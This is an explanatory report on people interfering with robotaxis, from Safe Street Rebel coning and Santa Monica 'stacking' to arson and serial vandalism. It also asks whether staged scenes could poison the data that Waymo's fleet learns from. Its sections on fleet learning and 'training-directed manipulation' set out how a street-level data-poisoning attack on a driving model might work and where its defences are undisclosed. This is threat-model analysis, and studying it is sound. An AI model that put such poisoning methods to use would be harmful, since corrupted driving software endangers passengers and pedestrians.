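# What Public Interference with Robotaxis Shows about Who Would Manipulate Them

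## How robotaxis react to people and how their recordings become training data

A robotaxi is a taxi that drives itself on public roads with no human driver inside. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs the best-known American service. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), the company had about 3,000 cars in February 2026, which drove more than four million miles and gave more than 400,000 rides each week. Tesla and Zoox run rival services.

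Interference is any deliberate act by an outsider that stops, traps, damages, confuses or tests a robotaxi. People who resent the cars or are curious about them stand in front of them, box them in, smash their windows, set them on fire, or try odd things to see what happens. Most interference is easy to notice because it leaves a car stuck or broken.

Robotaxis record what happens around them, and the companies use some of those recordings to change the software that every car runs. Someone could also try a less visible kind of interference, staging scenes in front of the cars so that the software learns the wrong thing. Judging how likely this is requires knowing why the cars stop for people and where the recordings go.

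### Why the car stops

Waymo's cars sense the street with cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes how software merges the signals into a picture of nearby objects, predicts what other road users will do next, and proposes a path. Separate software on board then checks the path. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes this check as a hard backstop that intervenes when a proposed path breaks a physical or legal limit or risks a collision.

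When a person stands right in front of a robotaxi, any path forward risks a collision, so none should pass the check, and the car stays where it is.

Doug Fulop was riding in a Waymo in San Francisco in January 2026 when a man crossed in front of it, doubled back, punched the windows and shouted that he wanted to kill the three people inside for giving money to a robot. The attack lasted about six minutes, according to *Trapped! Inside a self-driving car during an anti-robot attack*, a New York Times story reprinted in The Star. A human taxi driver would have left at once, but the car drove off only when cheering bystanders distracted the man and he moved far enough away.

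A robotaxi stops for a person standing in its path, whatever that person intends. If it drove at people whenever its software classified them as hostile, it would eventually hit someone it had misclassified. But this also means that anyone willing to stand in the road can hold the car there, without tools or any knowledge of software.

Tampering has a similar effect. According to the passenger safety plan in Waymo's *Advice Letter Summary Form* (2026), a filing with California's utilities regulator, a car that detects manipulation of its outside sensors will come to a safe stop, or remain stopped, until it can safely proceed.

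People can stop a robotaxi by placing a traffic cone on its hood, which is known as coning. KQED, a San Francisco public broadcaster, described two masked people doing this to a driverless car in 2023. They belonged to Safe Street Rebel, an anonymous activist group. After they ran up and set the cone on the hood, the car's side lights began to flash orange, and it would not move until someone removed the cone.

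Waymo adjusts how cautious its cars are, so their reactions to people can change over time. Chris Ludwick, a product director at the company, said in The Wall Street Journal's *Waymos Self Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025) that Waymo had been trying to make the cars "confidently assertive" because overly passive ones disrupt traffic. Cones also don't always stop the cars, even in real work zones. A passenger in ABC7 Los Angeles' *California passenger stuck inside self-driving Waymo car through construction zone* (2026) said his Waymo drove through the cones of a work zone on Highway 101 and then sped up. *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026) reports that Waymo suspended its freeway service that May over trouble with construction zones. A trick that stops a car one year may therefore fail the next, and a report of coning from 2023 is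 weak evidence of what a cone does now.

### What remote staff can and cannot do

A car that is stuck or can't determine how to proceed can send a question to remote assistance staff, who answer from a distance. In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how this works. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, replied that its staff can offer information or advice but cannot drive the truck. Zoox gave a similar answer about its robotaxis.

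According to Waymo's reply to the senator, the car's software starts the exchange with a remote agent. The agent may answer a question about the scene or suggest a path around an obstacle, usually within seconds, and the software can accept or reject the advice. In most cases the software resolves the situation before the agent answers. Agents can also prompt a stopped car to creep forward at 2 mph to get it out of a lane on a fast road, but by the date of the letter nobody had used this tool outside training. Tesla gives its staff more control, letting them drive the car themselves as a last resort, starting from a standstill, at no more than 10 mph.

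Waymo has about 70 agents on duty at any time, or one for roughly every 43 cars. They do not watch the cars continuously, and they can do little about a person who refuses to move. They can play a recorded message through the car's outside speakers that asks for space or warns that the authorities are coming, call the police, or send a crew. Waymo told Fulop's party that it would not direct the car away while someone stood nearby. Another San Francisco rider, Sherman Watson, was stuck in a Waymo for about ten minutes in May 2026 while two vandals shattered its windshield, and Barmann reports that he could not get customer service to move the car.

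Sometimes a person at the scene is quicker. When a Waymo halfway through a U-turn blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin, Texas, a police officer climbed in and drove the car into a parking garage. The episode took under three minutes, according to Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026).

Remote assistance can also be overloaded. In December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's software treats a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, but it sometimes sends a request to a human for confirmation. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) acknowledges that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dead signals that Saturday and sent so many requests at once that answers came late, which added to the jams. A post at Stanford CIS, an internet law centre, pointed out that some stranded robotaxis were blocking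 other robotaxis.

Critics doubt the industry's claim that remote staff matter little. The safety researcher Koopman (2026), in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, argues that all robotaxis have remote drivers and that the question is whether the car and assistant together are safe enough. He has a point, at least about the staff's influence. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, in *Remote Back Seat Operators*, cites a federal investigation of a Waymo that relied on wrong information from a remote assistant, which its software could have rejected, and passed a school bus with its stop sign out.

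All seven companies refused to tell the senator how often their remote staff step in. Waymo called the figure a trade secret. Outsiders therefore cannot use that figure to estimate how often people bother the cars, although the companies presumably could.

### From a cone to a software update

Fleet learning means using recordings from vehicles in service to retrain or adjust the software that all of them run. Waymo has described its version in two blog posts, published in December 2025 and August 2026. Both were written to reassure the public, but they agree with each other and are specific enough to follow.

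When someone puts a cone on the hood of a Waymo, the car stops and its sensors keep recording. Its software may well send a question to remote assistance, and Waymo logs every exchange between an agent and a car. The company should therefore have a record of the street beforehand, the person carrying the cone, the long wait, and any advice from staff.

Four million miles of driving a week is too much for people to watch, so Waymo uses a model called the Critic to go through driving logs and flag poor driving. Waymo also uses complaints and comments from riders and local people to find things worth examining. A car that sits on an open street for ten minutes seems a good candidate for flagging, but Waymo does not say how the Critic scores a car that a stranger has immobilised on purpose. It might count the wait as a fault or as the right response.

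The company then extracts the relevant data, and other software labels it by category. Correct labelling is important for a cone because the car should respond differently to one marking a closed lane than to one a vandal put on its hood. A system that confused the two would learn the wrong behaviour from either.

For each flagged event, Waymo generates a better alternative to what the car did and uses that alternative as the training example. With the cone, the better behaviour might be to call for help sooner, or to wait just as before. The person with the cone creates the situation, but Waymo decides what the software should learn from it. Anyone trying to teach the fleet something false would have to get past that decision. Whether interference could still distort learning is a separate question.

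Retraining starts with large models that are too big to run in a car. Waymo trains smaller models to reproduce what the large ones do, and uses the smaller models on the road. It also uses reinforcement learning, in which the software drives in a simulator and receives rewards or penalties for what it does.

Simulation can also turn one unusual event into many practice runs. Waymo (2026) showed a simulated drive in which a vehicle comes the wrong way. The drive begins as a recording of a real event and continues with camera and lidar images that a model generates. In McKinsey's *‘The inflection point has arrived’*, Waymo's Saswat Panigrahi recalls a car in Phoenix doing about 90 mph in a 25 mph zone. The company might rarely see such a thing again, but in simulation its engineers can vary the speed of every vehicle in the scene.

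Waymo tests the new software in the simulator, uses the Critic to verify that the fault is gone, and puts the result through a safety review before releasing the update to the cars.

Within days of the power cut, Waymo announced an update that gives every car more information about regional outages, so that the cars cross intersections more decisively where the traffic lights are out. It did not say whether this involved retraining a model or only giving the existing one an extra piece of information. The episode shows that an event in one city can lead to a software change in every car, but not whether recordings of the event were used to make that change.

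Some reactions spread across a fleet without any learning. If one Waymo encounters an unplanned road closure, the company can quickly route the others around the area. A person who fakes a closure might therefore divert many cars without changing the software.

Waymo used to rely heavily on data from cars with human drivers, but it now says that its driverless mileage far exceeds the mileage in that older data. The driverless recordings include whatever strangers do to a car when nobody is driving it.

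Other companies have disclosed less. Aurora reviews recorded remote-assistance sessions to improve its product, so a stuck vehicle can lead to software changes this way too. Tesla told the senator that it logs all remote actions and audits selected sessions every week. It described this as a safety measure and did not mention training.

Waymo does not state how bad an event must be before the Critic flags it, what share of flagged events ends up in training, how much weight one event gets relative to the others, or how long the usual delay is between a recording and a release. It also does not mention scenes that people set up on purpose in either of its two accounts, so an outsider cannot tell whether staff or software filter them out. Waymo may have no defence against such scenes, or it may have one and prefer not to disclose it.

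### Four aims behind one cone

A staged scene is a road situation that someone arranges so that a robotaxi will perceive it and react. A cone on the hood is a crude example, and a row of cones across an open lane is a more elaborate one. People can stage scenes for quite different purposes.

Someone might stop a robotaxi as a protest, to keep it off a street, or to hold it still while they damage it. Someone else might be curious how it will react, or might hope that the recording will lead the whole fleet to drive differently after a later update.

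| Aim | What the person wants from the cone | When the result shows |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping the car | A car that stands still | Within seconds |
| Damaging it | A target that cannot drive away | Within minutes |
| Finding out how it reacts | An observation, perhaps a video | Within seconds |
| Changing what the fleet learns | A recording that enters training and shifts later behaviour | After a software release, if ever |

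Data poisoning means deliberately corrupting the data a system learns from so that it later behaves wrongly, for example by breaking into a company's servers and altering the labels on its recordings. Training-directed manipulation is data poisoning done in the street, by staging scenes to change what a fleet learns and not merely what one car does at that moment. It requires no access to anyone's computers. A motivated manipulator is a person or group that has a reason to stage scenes against a fleet and is willing to accept the effort and risk.

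All four people look alike to a bystander, because each walks up to a car and puts a cone on it. The car's cameras record the same few seconds each time, and any police report would be much the same. The consequences also overlap, since even a protester who has never heard of fleet learning leaves a recording that might end up in training.

The circumstances of an act can distinguish the possible motives for it. The pair that KQED watched made sure the car was empty, set down the cone and cycled away. That fits people who wanted to stop the car without frightening a passenger. It fits vandals poorly, because they would have stayed to damage it. It doesn't show whether the two had thought about the recordings. Evidence of that would have to come from their own words or from a pattern that makes little sense otherwise, such as someone repeatedly setting up the same scene for many cars while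 showing no interest in any particular one.

There is plenty of evidence about people who stop, damage or test robotaxis, but attempts to manipulate what a fleet learns would be hard to recognise even if they were happening. Any estimate of who would make such attempts, and how often, therefore has to be inferred from the visible interference, and it is not obvious how much that interference can show.

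## Campaigners and neighbours who explain why they block robotaxis

The most direct evidence of why people interfere with robotaxis is their own statements, and two campaigns have left plenty of them. In San Francisco, Safe Street Rebel put traffic cones on driverless cars in 2023 and let reporters watch. In Santa Monica, near Los Angeles, neighbours of two charging lots began blocking Waymo's cars in 2025, and a lawsuit later brought some of their private messages into court.

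### Coning before a vote in San Francisco

Safe Street Rebel opposed cars in general before it turned to robotaxis. Mission Local (2023), a San Francisco news site, reports that the group first drew attention in 2021, when the city wanted to open the Great Highway, a coastal road, to cars. The next year its members blocked vehicles parked in bike lanes, with signs that read "So sorry, just a minute".

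In 2023 the California Public Utilities Commission was preparing to vote on whether Waymo and Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, could carry paying passengers throughout San Francisco at any hour. KQED reports that the group started coning because of the coming vote. On 5 July, eight days before the expected vote, the group announced a "Week of Cone" online. *Angry San Franciscans are sabotaging Waymo and Cruise robotaxis* (Taylor, 2023) describes a video in which the group demonstrated a coning, told viewers to make sure the car was empty, and added that "anyone can do it". One of the group's posts drew about 4.6 million views within days.

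In its posts, the group accused robotaxis of blocking buses and emergency vehicles and adding to traffic, and called them a "surveillance nightmare". City officials shared some of these complaints. San Francisco's fire chief said her department had logged 66 incidents with the cars since May 2022, including some in which cars ran over fire hoses or drove into active fire scenes. Members also objected more broadly to companies using the city as a testing ground. One told Mission Local that people can choose which technology they want in their society.

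The campaign was small. On the night of 8 July, when a Mission Local reporter went along, four people on bicycles stopped three cars and went home at eleven. On their best night that week they stopped about ten, and they sometimes stopped the same Cruise car more than once. KQED put the total at dozens over a few months. The companies said they had about 400 robotaxis on San Francisco's streets at night that summer, so even on that best night the group stopped roughly one in forty.

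Waymo called coning vandalism, said the group misunderstood how the cars work, and promised to notify the police. Cruise told Taylor that the cones had little impact on its fleet, but also that they interfered with free rides for late-night workers. Neither company answered when KQED asked why a cone could disable the cars. The city's transport agency had also complained about stuck robotaxis, and it refused to endorse anything that would cause more of the cars to get stuck.

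The commission voted in August, a month later than expected, and approved the expansion by three to one. An NPR (2023) story published on 26 August, which KQED also carried, describes the campaign group's members still going out at night with cones after losing the vote.

### Stacking in Santa Monica

The Santa Monica dispute started over noise. Waymo began charging cars at two Broadway lots beside apartment buildings in November 2024, according to *Court halts overnight charging operations at Waymo facilities in Santa Monica* (Hall, 2026), although some earlier reports say January 2025. Neighbours soon complained about humming, flashing lights, workers talking at night and, above all, beeping. Regulations require electric cars to make a sound when they reverse, and these cars reversed whenever they left a charger. In a report by the Los Angeles television station KTLA (2025), Christopher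 Potter, who started a petition, estimated that this happened dozens of times an hour.

At least some neighbours did not object to robotaxis at first. One of them, Darius Boorn, says in Newser's *Protesting Residents Resort to 'Stacking the Waymos'* (2025) that he thought the lots were "cool" until the noises started.

Complaining through official channels achieved little at first. The city found that the noise did not break local limits, and Potter's petition had only 140 signatures by 29 May 2025. By then some residents were using cones, their own cars and their bodies to keep Waymos out of the lots. They called this "stacking the Waymos" because the cars queued behind the obstruction. Palisades News' *Waymo Faces Escalating Tensions in Santa Monica Over Noise Complaints* (2025), which relays reporting by the Los Angeles Times, says that Waymo called the police on residents six times and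 tried and failed to get a temporary restraining order against one of them. Police had arrested nobody by December 2025, according to The Independent's *Waymo sues Santa Monica for trying to stop it charging driverless cars*.

The man who says he invented stacking, and who goes by "Stacker One", explained his reasons in spring 2026 to The Samohi, the student newspaper of Santa Monica High School. He said he started in late January 2025 because the city had done nothing, and that he counted on the cars being "programmed pretty well to not run you over". He would stand in front of them or walk very slowly ahead of them, at the end of the alley farthest from the apartments. "My goal was to do anything that could somehow cause Waymo to stop operating," he said. The paper reports that Waymo sued him in March 2025. This is probably the same case as the failed restraining order.

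Nancy Taylor, who lives next to the lots, described a more heated confrontation, in which a neighbour used cones to keep the Waymos from leaving. A worker moved the cones, the neighbour put them back, and the two ended up hitting each other.

Some residents also belonged to a group chat called "stacking committee". The Samohi reports that many of the people who gave the city sworn statements had been members, but that only one of them has been reliably shown to have stacked cars. Paula Achter, a 69-year-old resident, says the noise forced her to change her sleeping habits. Waymo's lawyers claim in court papers quoted in MyNewsLA's *Judge: Waymo Can Depose Santa Monica Woman Critical of Recharge Stations* (2026) that she joined a "coordinated campaign" to block the cars, called herself "stacker P" and volunteered for overnight missions. On 12 June 2026 the judge ordered her to testify and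 hand over documents.

### Who caused the nuisance?

By then stacking had become an argument in a larger conflict. In November 2025 the Santa Monica City Council voted 6–0 to declare the lots a public nuisance (something that unreasonably harms the surrounding community) and to close them from 11 p.m. to 6 a.m. Waymo kept them open and sued the city on 17 December, and the city soon countersued. Ferris (2026), in *Lawsuits fly in dispute over Waymo's Santa Monica charging station*, calls the conflict the first serious dispute over robotaxi charging.

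In April 2026 Waymo told the court that the city's main witnesses had worked together to disrupt its operations, and that this had directly caused the disturbances they complained about. The city's lead lawyer, Romy Ganschow, told The Samohi that there was no evidence for this and that Waymo had taken text messages out of context. According to a later account, *Waymo Seeks Stay of Injunction Pending Appeal of Overnight Operations Ban* (2026), Waymo still says that residents' interference created the nuisance.

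Waymo's argument is probably partly right. A queue of blocked cars is itself congestion, and Dylan Moore, one of the city's own witnesses, said the cars beep when they back away from an obstruction, so blocking them may have made the beeping worse. But stacking cannot explain the original complaints, because Stacker One says he began only after the city had failed to act on the problem. Neither side has published a count of blocked cars that would show how much of the later trouble the residents caused.

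On 27 July 2026, Judge Bradley Phillips issued a preliminary injunction closing the lots overnight until trial. He found a reasonable probability that the city would win and concluded that noise, lights and traffic from the overnight operations were disturbing people in their homes. *Judge Halts Waymo's Overnight Operations* (Casuso, 2026) quotes his statement that both sides had tried to reduce the disturbance but had not eliminated it.

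*Waymo Denied Stay of Injunction for Overnight Charging* (2026) reports that Phillips refused on 7 August to suspend the order while Waymo appealed. A week later the Court of Appeal suspended it temporarily, before hearing the city's side. The City of Santa Monica's *Court of Appeal temporarily stays Waymo injunction pending challenge* (2026) stresses that the judge's findings still stood. Hall (2026) reports in *Court Rules for Waymo in Santa Monica Legal Dispute* that in September the appeal court extended the suspension until it decides the appeal. The suspension let Waymo use the lots all night again, but it did not settle who caused the nuisance.

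### Publicity, practice and limits

Both groups took advantage of the cars' habit of waiting when something is in the way. They needed different things from it.

Safe Street Rebel's protest depended on publicity, because a company crew could arrive within about ten minutes to free a coned car. One organiser told NPR that a cone on a driverless car was "a funny image that could captivate people". About 35 news organisations asked for interviews. Members took turns giving them and turned down Fox News twice.

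Stacking could disrupt Waymo without publicity, since a car that can't reach a charger is a problem for the company even if nobody films it, but publicity still helped. Stacker One says that nobody cared about the lots for three or four months, until Waymo took him to court and the Los Angeles Times covered the story. He has an obvious interest in taking the credit, and the council might have acted anyway because of the noise.

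Both campaigns involved some planning. The San Francisco group rode through streets where robotaxis were common and collected abandoned cones in advance. The Santa Monica residents were already complaining about lost sleep, yet if Waymo's lawyers are right, they organised overnight shifts through the group chat.

After several nights of practice, members of Safe Street Rebel could spot a driverless car through the leaves of a tree. One night they tried to cone a Waymo with dark windows and heard a woman inside swear at them, so they agreed to call out "clear" once they were sure a car was empty. They describe learning to find cars and avoid passengers, but not trying different objects to see how the software would respond, or returning weeks later to check whether it had changed. Stacker One likewise says he had a method that worked and kept using it. An unsigned blog post, Noire TV Network's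 *Stacking The Future*, quotes another stacker talking about "routine experiments", but it gives no reporter or original outlet for the remark, so it is too weak to rely on.

Safe Street Rebel also had rules, and its members said that their "enemies are cars, not people in cars". They avoided stopping cars at bus stops or in the middle of an intersection, and they said they did not take cones marking real hazards. Stacker One seems to have had a similar concern for bystanders in choosing the far end of the alley. These limits are voluntary, and the case of the woman in the Waymo shows how easily one could fail. But anyone who takes them seriously has a reason not to teach a whole fleet to drive badly, because that would hurt passengers and pedestrians.

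The groups differed most in what might have satisfied them. Achter said she wanted Waymo to close the lots from 11 p.m. to 6 a.m. and consider moving them. Ganschow says the city offered eight or ten smaller changes as an alternative to closing overnight, including sending the cars around a wider area so they didn't keep passing the same windows. Waymo called that too burdensome. Stacker One's stated goal went further than Achter's, but his complaint was also about the lots. Safe Street Rebel objected to any driverless cars on its city's streets, so the companies could have offered it little short of leaving.

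The Santa Monica neighbours got some changes to the cars. Waymo says it updated its software to make reversing quieter and switch off lights during charging, and that it changed how vehicles behave in the area. The Independent reports that the city acknowledged in September 2025 that noise complaints had subsided, though the council voted two months later to close the lots overnight. It is unclear how much of this came from stacking and how much from complaints and talks with regulators. Either way, people with a specific grievance could get Waymo to change its software by making it known. Staging scenes in the hope of influencing a future update would have been slower and much less certain.

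### What participants may leave out

None of the participants in these accounts talks about corrupting what the cars learn. This is weaker evidence than it may seem.

People who admit to a prank or a protest may not admit to something worse. Safe Street Rebel spoke to NPR only on condition of anonymity, because it was unclear whether coning was legal, and members told Mission Local that it was legally "more edgy" than their earlier protests. Anyone trying to make a fleet less safe would have good reason to avoid reporters, because doing so would be much harder to defend in public and would work better if the company did not know about it.

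Those who do give interviews are a selected group, since they tend to want attention, have a cause they think will win sympathy, and feel able to defend what they did. Police and court records cover some of the others, such as a man in Denver who also used cones. Researchers have also studied public comments on robotaxis, but anyone can write those without ever having interfered with a car.

Even a sincere account can be wrong. Stacker One recalled that the city had taken no action by late January 2025. According to emails that the Los Angeles Times obtained, city officials learned of the charging lots only after complaints began in February. He may have had other officials in mind, or misremembered the order of events more than a year later. People probably find it even easier to make their motives seem neater in hindsight than to do the same with dates.

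Members of Safe Street Rebel had some of the background needed to manipulate a fleet. Several worked in technology, and one said that people who work with code are often more sceptical of computers. They compared coning to the "original notion of hacking". They knew the cars were recording the street, because they complained that this invaded people's privacy, but nothing they told reporters suggests that they saw the recordings as a way to influence the software. Despite their technical knowledge, they chose coning, which any passer-by could understand and photograph.

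The Santa Monica court papers are useful because they draw on messages that people did not write for reporters. Waymo subpoenaed the city's witnesses for documents about stacking and about any effort to slow or block the cars. A message about teaching the software false lessons could have helped Waymo portray its opponents as saboteurs, but the claims reported in the press concern only physical blocking. This is modest evidence that this group had no such plan, and we can infer little from it about anyone else. The evidence is only modest because the press has quoted a small part of the filings and Waymo might prefer not to draw attention to a weakness in its training.

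Evidence of this kind may become scarcer because people organising similar campaigns may write less down, now that they know a company may be able to obtain their private messages. Nancy Taylor said she spent about 16 hours answering her subpoena and felt that Waymo was treating her like a criminal. Moore said that another witness regretted getting involved.

The Santa Monica case also shows why manipulators are hard to identify from the cars' recordings. Someone trying to manipulate the cars' training might repeat one scene for many cars, but the stackers did that too. They blocked one Waymo after another in the same alley and didn't care which cars they stopped. An engineer who had only the recordings could easily mistake them for manipulators. The simpler explanation, from their interviews and messages, is that they lived beside the alley and wanted to sleep.

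## Police and court records of crowd attacks and repeat offenders

Most people who attack a robotaxi never give an interview, but police reports and criminal charges record what some of them did and where, and sometimes what they told an officer. Some of these records predate the San Francisco cone incidents and come from the suburbs of Phoenix, Arizona, where Waymo began testing self-driving vans in late 2016.

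### Test vans in Arizona

Waymo's vans nearly always had an employee at the wheel who could take over. Police in Chandler, where Waymo did most of its testing, confirmed at least 21 attacks in about two years, according to KTAR News' *Waymo drivers coming under physical attack in Phoenix area* (2019). People threw rocks at the vans, swerved towards them and threatened the employees. One man came out of a park and slashed the tyre of a van waiting in traffic.

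In the most extreme case, Roy Haselton pointed a revolver at a van and its backup driver in August 2018. The van's camera helped police identify him, according to The Truth About Cars' *Guns, Drunks, and Rage* (2018), and he told them that he hated the cars and that Uber had killed someone. An Uber test car had killed a pedestrian in nearby Tempe that March. Haselton received a year of supervised probation, according to Stern's *People Are Attacking Driverless Waymo Vehicles in Tempe, Too* (2019).

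Police gave Erik O'Polka only a warning after several reports that he was trying to run Waymo vans off the road in his Jeep, once by driving straight at one. In *Driverless vehicles meet with animosity*, a New York Times story that ran in the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette, he and his wife said the trouble started when a van nearly hit their ten-year-old son. She also said that her husband "finds it entertaining to brake hard" in front of the vans, so he may have been acting for fun as well as in protest.

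Of the people in these police cases, O'Polka came closest to discussing how the cars learn. He said that Waymo needed "real-world examples" but that he did not want to be its "real-world mistake". He ran an information technology business and evidently understood that the company was using his streets to improve its software. He still tried to make the vans leave, and he said nothing about misleading them.

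Ryan Randazzo, the Arizona Republic reporter who first wrote about the attacks, thought almost none of them followed a driving mistake. In the KGOU interview *Why Phoenix Area Residents Are Attacking Waymo's Self-Driving Fleet* (2019), he attributed them to a general unease about companies testing this technology near people's homes. The O'Polkas' case is an exception if the near miss happened as they described it.

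Harassing the vans sometimes worked. In August 2018 a very drunk man named Charles Pinkham stood in front of a Waymo in Chandler and told the police that he was sick and tired of the vans in his neighbourhood. The employee inside declined to press charges, and Pinkham got a warning. The employee also said the company preferred to stop sending vans to the area, which was apparently what Pinkham wanted.

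Harassment also affected how the vans drove. In June 2018 a man in a PT Cruiser followed a Waymo around Tempe, brandishing a metal pipe, and within days he was swerving around two more in Chandler. According to police records Stern obtained, a Waymo representative did not want to prosecute but complained that the man's behaviour was making the company's drivers switch back to manual control. The vans then presumably recorded a human's driving instead of the software's, so the man was changing Waymo's test data in a small way, although nothing suggests that he knew or cared.

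The attacks continued after 2019. The Truth About Cars' *Not Everyone in Arizona Is a Fan of Waymo's Self-Driving Vans* (2021) mentions several people who threw eggs at the vans in 2020, including one who followed the vans all day in his car to egg more of them.

### Did the crowds choose robotaxis?

On the evening of 10 February 2024, the first day of the Lunar New Year, an empty Waymo drove into a crowd that was letting off fireworks in San Francisco's Chinatown. Someone jumped on the hood and smashed the windshield. Others covered the car in graffiti, broke its windows and threw a firework inside, starting a fire that destroyed the car.

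Firefighters heard that around ten people took part in destroying a Waymo robotaxi in San Francisco (Mollman, *Videos show San Francisco crowd destroying Waymo robotaxi*, 2024). A fire lieutenant said 10 to 15 people had surrounded the car (KTVU, *Waymo autonomous vehicle vandalized, set on fire in San Francisco*). Police identified one suspect, a 14-year-old boy, and searched his home on 27 March. The district attorney filed charges (San Francisco Police Department, *SFPD Autonomous Vehicle Arson Update 24-034*, 2024).

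Some evidence suggests that the crowd singled out the Waymo. Reuters reporters Jin and Roy describe a few other cars creeping through the intersection as people made way. They also spoke to Nathan Flurry, who rode in a Waymo through a different San Francisco crowd the next day. He said people who had been firing fireworks into the sky aimed them at his car once they saw it.

The corner was already disorderly before the attack. In Wind Newspaper's *The community concerned about the turmoil and autonomous taxi in flames incident* (2024), the leader of a merchants' association says that fireworks there had been out of control since the night before and that no police had come. Aaron Peskin, a San Francisco politician who wanted more regulation of self-driving cars, told Reuters that the attack might have been mischief by "a bunch of hoodlums" rather than "an anti-tech thing".

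The crowd probably did not come to Chinatown looking for a robotaxi. The one that arrived was easier to attack than the other cars because it stopped when it reached people and had nobody inside. The attack doesn't show whether any of the attackers also disliked robotaxis.

Protesters burned at least five Waymos in Los Angeles on 8 June 2025 during demonstrations against federal immigration raids, according to Scientific American's *Thermal Runaway Explains Why Waymo Cars Burned So Completely* (2025). *At least 6 Waymo autonomous vehicles have been vandalized amid anti-ICE protests* (Mathews, 2025) gives Waymo's own count of at least six damaged cars, including some that people vandalised but did not burn.

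Knowing how the cars got to the protest would help to show whether protesters chose them. Gitlin (2025) says in *Protesters summon, burn Waymo robotaxis in Los Angeles after ICE raids* that people summoned five cars and burned three. This version spread widely, helped by a post from an account that monitors police radio. The post, which the Daily Dot quotes, said that people kept calling Waymos and then setting them on fire.

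Other outlets were less sure. Wccftech's *LA Protesters Just Destroyed Several Waymo Self-Driving Cars* (2025) made the same claim, then retracted it as an error. 404 Media's *Waymo Pauses Service in Downtown LA Neighborhood* (2025) says nobody knew whether protesters had called the cars, ridden in them or come across them as they passed through. In *Why Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Became a Target of Protesters in Los Angeles*, de Guzman and Sutherland (2025) cite a Los Angeles Times account of a group walking up to a row of parked Waymos.

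The claim that someone summoned a car in order to burn it is unproven. If true, it would be strong evidence that the person wanted a robotaxi in particular. It would also have been reckless, because whoever ordered the ride would presumably have left an account and a payment record.

The protesters painted slogans on the cars against ICE, the immigration agency carrying out the raids. People also damaged Lime's electric rental scooters, and Waymo said it did not believe anyone had targeted its cars specifically. Jalopnik's *Los Angeles Protestors Torch Waymos In Anti-ICE Action* questions this, arguing that protesters started destroying cameras because police were threatening them with video evidence, and that each Waymo carries many cameras. The Los Angeles police had obtained Waymo footage for a hit-and-run investigation earlier that year. The Wall Street Journal gave the simpler explanation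 that burning cars blocked traffic.

None of these explanations has much to do with how robotaxis drive. Protesters could use the cars as barricades or attack them because they carry cameras, and in both cases they could destroy something expensive without hurting a driver. Burning a car is also an odd way to influence what a fleet learns, because the fire may destroy the recording.

Barmann briefly mentions a later fire in another empty robotaxi, around 4 July 2026. It may not have been an attack. Waymos drove over lit fireworks during the same holiday celebrations in San Francisco, so a stray firework could have started the fire.

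### Burton, Quinn and the man in Denver

A few people have repeatedly attacked robotaxis on their own. This takes more persistence than joining a crowd, and a motivated manipulator would need persistence too.

In June 2024 Waymo told San Francisco police that someone had slashed the tyres of 20 of its cars in three days. The San Francisco Police Department's *SFPD Makes Arrest in Serial Vandalism Case Involving Autonomous Vehicles 24-072* (2024) lists 17 times and places, four of them within 20 minutes on the first evening. Investigators concluded that one person, using one overdue rental car, was responsible for all the attacks, and arrested Ronaile Burton, 36.

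Burton's arrest involved damage to seven vehicles that were not Waymos, which complicates the impression of a planned campaign against Waymo that the list gives on its own. According to police, when a tow truck came to collect the rental car, Burton slashed the tyres and broke the windows of both vehicles, then vandalised five more nearby with people inside.

Prosecutors charged Burton with 17 felony counts of vandalism, and she pleaded not guilty. Her public defender called her "someone in need of help and not jail" and said social workers were looking for services for her, according to KQED's *Suspect in 17 Waymo Tire-Slashings Was Caught by Robotaxis' Cameras, Investigators Say*. He did not name an illness, and neither side explained why so many of the cars were Waymos.

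In August 2025 prosecutors charged Walker Reed Quinn, then 45, over four incidents in San Francisco's South of Market neighbourhood that summer, the first involving a cone. The San Francisco District Attorney's Office's *Man Charged in Connection With Multiple Vandalism Incidents of Waymo Vehicles* (2025) lists three counts of vandalism causing more than $400 of damage and one count for a smaller amount, with prior vandalism convictions.

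Hoodline's *Notorious SOMA Vandal Walker Reed Quinn's Waymo War Ends in Multiple Felonies* (2025), which the site wrote with help from AI, reports that prosecutors say Quinn jumped onto a Waymo's hood on 4 July and put a cone over its lidar. On 11 August, he allegedly stamped on another Waymo's windshield until it caved in, while a passenger was inside. Video of the August attack shows him shouting incoherently and hitting the car with his belt.

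Quinn's arrests for vandalism and other offences go back to 2015. At the time of the alleged attacks, he was on release in other felony cases, one of which also involved damage to a Waymo. He had used the same object as Safe Street Rebel, but his record does not resemble that of a protester who targets only empty cars.

The longest series of incidents is in Denver, where Waymo began service in September 2026. Police believe that one man with a beard and a ponytail has attacked its cars at least 30 times since then. Slashdot's *A Man In Denver Has Been Trapping Waymos* (2026) quotes a police report on his method. He stops his silver Toyota Corolla in front of a Waymo, takes orange cones out of the trunk and places them around the car so it can't leave. Then he throws eggs at it, sometimes from his driver's seat.

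The Corolla belongs to a company that leases cars to ride-hailing drivers, including drivers for Lyft, which competes with Waymo. Tangermann (2026), in *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones*, suggests that the man may therefore resent driverless taxis. That is plausible, but it is only an inference from who owns the car. Nobody has identified him or published an explanation from him, and he may not drive for Lyft.

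If the inference is right, the case deserves more attention than an incident involving 30 cartons of eggs might seem to. Someone who loses income to robotaxis has a reason to act against them for as long as they compete with him, and he would also gain if the whole fleet drove worse.

The reports differ on how much the egging cost Waymo. Stumpf, in *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months*, puts the cost of cleaning the cars at up to $2,000, and Slashdot says about $2,000, which could mean the price of cleaning one car. Tangermann says the incidents cost roughly $2,000 in total. The figure is most likely a total, since that comes to less than $70 for each of 30 incidents, which seems reasonable for washing off eggs, while $2,000 per incident would add up to about $60,000.

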